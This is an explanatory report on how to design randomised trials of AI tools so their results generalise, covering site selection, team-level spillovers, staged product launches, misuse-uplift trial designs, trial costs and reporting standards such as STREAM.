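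The assessment also uses benchmarks as a stand-in for research progress, and these are becoming less useful as models approach the top scores on many of Anthropic's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite such limits, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

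Employees' opinions are a weaker kind of internal record. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and METR's research had shown that people answer similar questions inaccurately.

METR also used its access to review Anthropic's next risk report, from August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

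Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the assessment. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outsiders also can't update the estimate when the next model arrives unless Anthropic gives an evaluator the same access again.

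## How should trials be designed so that their results carry further?

Researchers can prevent many of these problems when they design a trial, but each remedy takes more money or time, or makes the results less precise. Few teams could adopt them all, so teams have to work out which error would do the most damage to the decision they want to inform.

### Starting from the places that matter

In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) start with the places where someone will have to decide whether to adopt a programme, then work out which few trials would most improve those decisions. They do this instead of taking a convenience sample and asking at the end where the results apply.

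Suppose six software firms of equal size are considering an AI tool, and researchers can afford trials at two of them. As in the earlier invented trial, AI cuts experts' output by 10% and raises newcomers' output by 30%. Applying those figures to each firm's staff gives the predictions below. Licences and training cost each firm the equivalent of 12% of its output.

| Firm | Newcomers | Predicted effect on output | Predicted net gain, in points |
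|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −6% | −18 |
| B | 15% | −4% | −16 |
| C | 20% | −2% | −14 |
| D | 50% | +10% | −2 |
| E | 60% | +14% | +2 |
| F | 85% | +24% | +12 |

Picking two firms at random avoids favouritism, but has a 40% chance of drawing both from A, B and C or both from D, E and F. The statistician Elizabeth Tipton and colleagues developed an alternative, balanced sampling, which aims to make the sample resemble the target population. Researchers first sort the firms into groups of similar ones, in this case A to C and D to F. Newcomers average 15% of staff in one group and 65% in the other, so the researchers approach B and E, the firms closest to those averages. If B refuses, they ask A or C next, even if a firm in the other group is keener. Newcomers make up 37.5% of the staff at B and E together, close to the 40% across all six firms. *A Design-Based Approach to Improve External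 Validity in Welfare Policy Evaluations* (2016) considers the method for trials of welfare programmes, where many sites refuse and random sampling is rarely practical.

*Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of trial sites like deciding where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It assumes that the effects at two sites can differ by no more than a known limit, which might grow with the difference in their characteristics. Each firm then relies on the trial at the firm most like it, and the best pair has the smallest total distance. With trials at B and E, the distances from A to F are 5, 0, 5, 10, 0 and 25 points, or 45 in total, the lowest of the 15 possible pairs. Trials at E and F, where the predicted effects are largest, would give a total of 145.

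When effects vary a lot between places, it can be better to rely only on the nearest trial, because averaging in a distant one can add more error from bias than it removes by reducing noise. If effects hardly vary, researchers should pool the results and choose the sites that give the most precise estimates.

Gechter and colleagues' method would select a different pair because it also accounts for which decisions a trial could change. Suppose each firm's true effect is equally likely to be 10 points above or below the prediction, independently of the others, and a trial reveals which. A, B and C would lose money even in the better case, and F would gain even in the worse one, so a trial at any of these firms would not change its decision. Without a trial, D would not buy the tool and E would. A trial at D would reveal a net gain of 8 points half the time, so it is worth 4 points on average.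 A trial at E would reveal a net loss of 8 points half the time, which the firm could then avoid, so it is also worth 4. D and E are therefore the best pair, worth 8 points in total, compared with 4 for B and E.

This method needs good initial predictions. If the tool would help experts at A in a way nobody expected, trials at D and E might never reveal it. Gechter and colleagues reduce this risk by combining an economic model of people's behaviour with the simpler assumption that effects are similar in similar places. In their full method, the results of a trial at one site also change the predictions for others.

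### How much does the choice of sites matter?

Gechter and colleagues applied the method to a programme that teaches poor households in South Asia to receive money by phone from relatives working elsewhere. They calculated that trials at the best pair of sites in Bangladesh would lead to more than seven times the benefit of trials at the worst pair. The best pair was only 8% better than the worst in Pakistan and 6% better in India, mainly because the right decision was already clear in many places.

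On the same budget, adding sites helped only up to a point, because each new site had fixed costs that left money for fewer households. The benefit began to fall at the third site in Pakistan and at the fifth or sixth in Bangladesh. In Bangladesh, running the trial only at the one or two sites with the highest predicted effects and applying the average result everywhere would have done harm overall.

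These calculations come from the same model that chose the sites, so the method was bound to do well. When Montiel Olea and colleagues compared three formal methods on 41 migration routes in Bangladesh, each method chose a different pair of routes. *AExGym* (2024), a set of tests for experimental designs, used data from Meager's microcredit study to compare random choice with a standard design that selects sites by their characteristics. The standard design was worse at predicting whether the effect at the remaining sites was positive or negative. That test included none of the three methods above, but it shows that a formal method can do worse than random choice. The case for avoiding very unusual sites is stronger than the case for any particular formal method.

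Typical sites are also the wrong choice for learning how effects vary. For that purpose, Dehejia and colleagues recommend adding the sites that differ most from those already studied. After trials at B and E, the next trial should therefore be at F, which is 25 points from its nearest neighbour.

All of these methods require data on places that nobody has studied yet. Researchers may know how many programmers a firm employs but not how skilled those programmers are with AI, which could matter more. Researchers also can't simply work with the first partner who agrees.

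### Recording what stays out

Choosing sites carefully helps less if half of them refuse to take part. In Allcott's energy trials, measured characteristics explained less than a third of the decline in effects, so replacing a firm that refuses with a similar one may not remove the bias. Researchers should record every site they approach, whether it agreed, and, if not, why. If they also asked the sites that refuse two or three questions about how much they use AI and what they expect from it, the answers would at least suggest the direction of the bias.

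The same applies to tasks, so before programmers decide what to enter in a trial, researchers can ask them to list all the work they expect to do that month. In the earlier example, programmers entered 60% of their tasks, and AI saved 22.5% of the time on those. If it could save between 0% and 90% of the time on the rest, the average saving across all tasks is between 13.5% and 49.5%. To narrow that range, researchers could pay programmers extra to enter a random sample of the tasks they withheld. In the example, AI would save an average of about 54% on the sampled tasks, which would bring the overall estimate to the true figure of 35%.

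The extra pay might have to be high, and some people might leave such tasks off the list. Assigning everyone the same task, as METR did in its later pilot, avoids the problem but gives up the variety of real work.

### Treating whole teams and districts

Choosing better sites does not address competition or spillovers, which Montiel Olea and colleagues assume are absent within a site. In *Experimentation at Scale* (2017), the economists Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus argue for larger trials, in which researchers draw participants from a wider population, treat more people, and randomise larger units, such as whole districts. Their trial of a new payment system in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh covered 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. The government ran the system, so the result included the effects of delivery problems that a small pilot would have missed.

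Researchers can learn more by also varying the share of people treated in each group, as Crépon and colleagues did in French job markets. Suppose a company randomly gives an AI tool to no one in some teams, half the people in others, and everyone in the rest. The table shows output per person, where 100 is the output in teams without AI.

| Share of team with AI | People with AI | People without AI | Team average |
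|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 115 | 95 | 105 |
| Everyone | 106 | | 106 |

In the half-treated teams, people without the tool lose time reviewing their colleagues' extra code. An ordinary trial within those teams would show a gain of 20 points, but giving everyone the tool raises output by only 6. The company would also learn that it could get most of the benefit by buying half as many licences.

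This design requires many more people, because members of the same team tend to do well or badly together. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the team's size and r is the correlation between teammates' results. With ten people per team and a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 2.8 times as many participants. If 200 people in each group would have been enough, the company needs 560 in each group, or 56 teams.

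A company can vary AI use among its own teams but not among its competitors. To measure effects on prices or wages, researchers would have to randomise towns or occupations, and they couldn't stop people in the untreated towns from using a chatbot. A government could instead randomise something it controls, such as subsidies or free training. That would measure the effect of additional AI use, which may be what the government needs to know before it pays for more.

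### Using a product launch

Companies often introduce a tool in stages. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed sees these launches as a neglected source of evidence, and a cheap one because the company can't give the tool to everyone at once anyway. The participants are also the real users, so researchers don't have to recruit substitutes.

The comparison is most reliable if the company randomises the order in which offices get the tool. If it gives the tool to a third of its offices in January, another third in April and the rest in July, researchers can compare offices with and without it for six months. If managers put the keenest offices first, the result has the same selection bias as a trial with volunteers. Basing the order on operational limits, such as server capacity, is safer, as long as the outcomes being measured were following similar trends in early and late offices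 beforehand.

The comparison ends in July, just when staff may have begun to reorganise their work around the tool. To measure the effect after a year, the company would have to make some offices wait longer, which becomes expensive if the tool works and unpopular if people want it. Staff in the waiting offices may also use a rival tool. The company decides whether to publish, so researchers should agree with it on publication before they know the result.

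### Designs for misuse

Researchers can't measure misuse through product launches, so volunteers still have to stand in for attackers. The main design question is how to make volunteers' results more informative about people who choose their own methods and keep trying.

Researchers could offer several harmless tasks that each stand for a different route, and let participants choose instead of assigning everyone the same one. Access to AI would still be assigned at random, so the difference between the groups' success rates, counting success by any route, would be a fair estimate of AI's effect. That effect should include any help AI gives people in finding an easier route. However, the researchers would need equipment and judges for every route, and publishing a list of the routes on which AI helps most could itself be dangerous.

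Measuring partial progress makes a trial more sensitive. Detecting a doubling in final success from 5% to 10% takes about 435 people in each group. If 20% of people reach a halfway stage without AI, detecting a doubling to 40% takes about 80 in each group. Several people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend measuring such intermediate stages. But AI could help people reach the halfway stage without helping them complete the final step. Researchers should therefore choose the stages before the trial and explain why each one matters for the threat model.

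A trial can also separate the model's capabilities from people's skill in using it. One expert expected little uplift for complete beginners, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about AI. Researchers could test this with three groups: one with the internet, one with AI, and one with AI plus several weeks of training in using it. They could then compare the last two groups to see how much the untrained group's results understate the effect on more practised users. Longer training would, however, make the trial slower and give participants more time to drop out.

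To study misuse by experts, researchers could recruit teams that each lack one specialist and give half of them AI. They could then test whether a team with AI does as well on a harmless problem as a team with the specialist, which matches Anthropic's concern that a model might replace rare experts. Such trials would be small, since even 20 teams of three in each group would require 120 experts. At that size, if 30% of the teams without AI succeeded, the trial could reliably detect only a rise to about 73% or more.

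### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial and wrote about it for METR, proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year. Developers would keep testing each new model with benchmarks, and the trials would show whether benchmark scores still tracked what people could do with the models. Righetti also suggests that if trials were constantly needed, one trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out.

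The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark on later models, but models outscore experts on most benchmarks within months, so Righetti thinks the yearly costs of trials and benchmarks are closer than they look.

The budget would still have to grow. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, and at that price the 870 people needed to detect a doubling from 5% would cost $10.8 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. Testing an additional model is straightforward once people are there to use it, but it makes each group smaller. Splitting 153 people among three groups instead of two leaves only 51 in each.

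Righetti thinks skilled staff are a greater constraint than money. Four people worked on the trial full time for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Experience should make later trials faster, but even if each still took a year, two teams staggering their starts could finish one every six months. AI companies could jointly pay for the trials, or governments' AI safety institutes could run them.

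Even on this schedule, trials would be much less frequent than new model releases. Developers launched four models during the trial's eight weeks, and at that rate about 13 would appear between one trial and the next. Righetti's answer to this problem depends on whether the benchmarks can identify the models that need closer study. If a trial shows that they can't, developers will have no quick substitute until researchers build better benchmarks.

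Models can also change during a trial without a new release. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. To prevent this, researchers need developers to keep a fixed version available for the length of a study.

### Fixed tasks and realistic conditions

Repeated trials are easier to compare if they use the same tasks. Some of the experts proposed shared task libraries, so that each team would not have to pay to design its own. Paskov and colleagues warn that standardisation may lead researchers to study what is measurable instead of what is meaningful. Fixed tasks also become less like real work as AI takes over parts of a job, and published tasks may end up in a model's training data.

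As a compromise, researchers can keep seven of every ten tasks from one trial to the next and replace the other three. They can compare results over time on the seven they kept, and use the new ones to check whether the old tasks still represent the work. The comparisons over time are less precise because they use only part of the data.

More realistic trials are also easier to cheat in. Suppose a six-month trial lets people work at home, and 30% of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group. A true effect of 10 points would then be measured as 7, and detecting it would take about twice as many participants. The experts suggest lending people restricted laptops, keeping the groups on different schedules, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to breaking the rules. An amnesty lets researchers estimate how much cheating distorted the result,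 but removing those who confess from the analysis would make the groups less comparable. Restricted laptops prevent more cheating but take away some of the realism that working at home was meant to provide.

If the budget allows, running both a short supervised trial and a longer one at home would be more informative than running a single trial that compromises between the two. If the results are close, contamination and the artificial setting probably don't matter much. If they differ, the researchers will at least know they can't rely on a single figure.

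### Stating expectations in advance

A trial's result is easier to interpret if people recorded beforehand what they expected. Without the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, many readers of the laboratory trial might have decided afterwards that its result was obvious. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts would also ask decision-makers, before a trial starts, how well its tasks represent the real danger and what each possible result would imply. Decision-makers would then find it harder to dismiss the tasks as unrealistic if they disliked the result.

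In *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (2017), the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang and Erik Snowberg extend this idea to other places. They ask authors to include "structured speculation", a separate section that predicts where else the result will hold, precisely enough that a later trial could prove the prediction wrong. Authors often know things that aren't in their data, such as how much help participants needed or which manager made the programme work.

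For the six software firms, the authors might predict a gain of at least 10% where newcomers make up more than half of the staff and no gain where they make up less than a fifth, while making no prediction about teams whose agents work unattended. If a later trial at firm F found a gain of only 3%, the prediction would be wrong, and readers would know which assumption to doubt. A general warning that results may differ elsewhere can't be tested in this way.

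Structured speculation takes almost no effort, but authors have reasons to do it badly. Broad predictions make a trial look more important, and vague ones protect its authors from embarrassment. Journals or funders could counter this by recording predictions and checking them against later trials, though the record would take years to become useful.

### Reporting standards

Readers can judge where a result applies only if they know what the researchers did. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations, lists what a developer should disclose about a dangerous-capability test, from the exact version of the model to the way graders scored its answers. It includes a three-page template. Under the standard, developers should also state what would prove a conclusion wrong, give predictions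 for the near future, describe any notable disagreements about the results, and say how long they had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, developers should show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

STREAM grades the report rather than the test, so a poor test could still score well if it is fully reported. Version 1 has only preliminary guidance for uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is meant to fill that gap. Each of its 33 guidelines has steps to follow, a reason and the stage of research at which it applies. The recommendations include choosing subgroups in advance, making the sample large enough to compare them, and grouping participants by their skill with AI.

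The guidelines also link the strength of a claim to how far others have checked it. At the lowest of four levels, researchers say whether they followed practices such as registering their plan. At the second they share their data and code, at the third an independent party verifies them, and at the fourth others repeat the analysis or the whole trial. According to the paper, repeats of studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. A firm that budgets for the full effect from one unrepeated trial is therefore probably too optimistic.

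One guideline is a poor fit for safety decisions. It sets the threshold for new claims at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to avoid false findings in a young field. A trial would need about 70% more participants to keep the usual 80% power at this threshold. Without them, it would miss more real effects, and missing a dangerous capability could be much worse than a false alarm. The guidelines partly address this by also recommending effect sizes and confidence intervals, which show how large an undetected effect could be.

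Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. According to the paper, they will be demanding for some teams, and adopting only some of them may not work well because they depend on one another. A small team might reasonably start with disclosure, which takes little time and lets readers see all the team's other choices.

### Matching the design to the decision

The table gives a suitable design for each of seven decisions. Most of these designs could also include registered forecasts and a record of refusals at little extra cost.

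| Decision | Estimate needed | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Should a firm buy an AI tool for all its staff? | Effect of the offer on finished work, at the firm's own take-up | Launch in stages, with teams in random order |
| Should a ministry put AI tutors in every school? | Average effect of the offer when ordinary teachers deliver it | Balanced sample of schools, randomised by school |
| Should a government subsidise AI training for job seekers? | Change in total employment, including people without the training | Random shares of job seekers treated in different towns, with none in some |
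| Does a new model need stronger safeguards than the last one? | Success rates with search, the old model and the new model | Three groups on the same tasks, with fixed model versions |
| Could novices use a model to cause mass harm? | Highest plausible success rate by any route | Several routes, trained users and measures of partial progress, repeated about every six months |
| Could a model replace a rare specialist? | Performance of teams with AI compared with teams that have the specialist | Expert teams working on harmless problems |
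| Where else will a result hold? | Between-site spread and the moderators that explain it | The same trial at many sites, including unusual ones |
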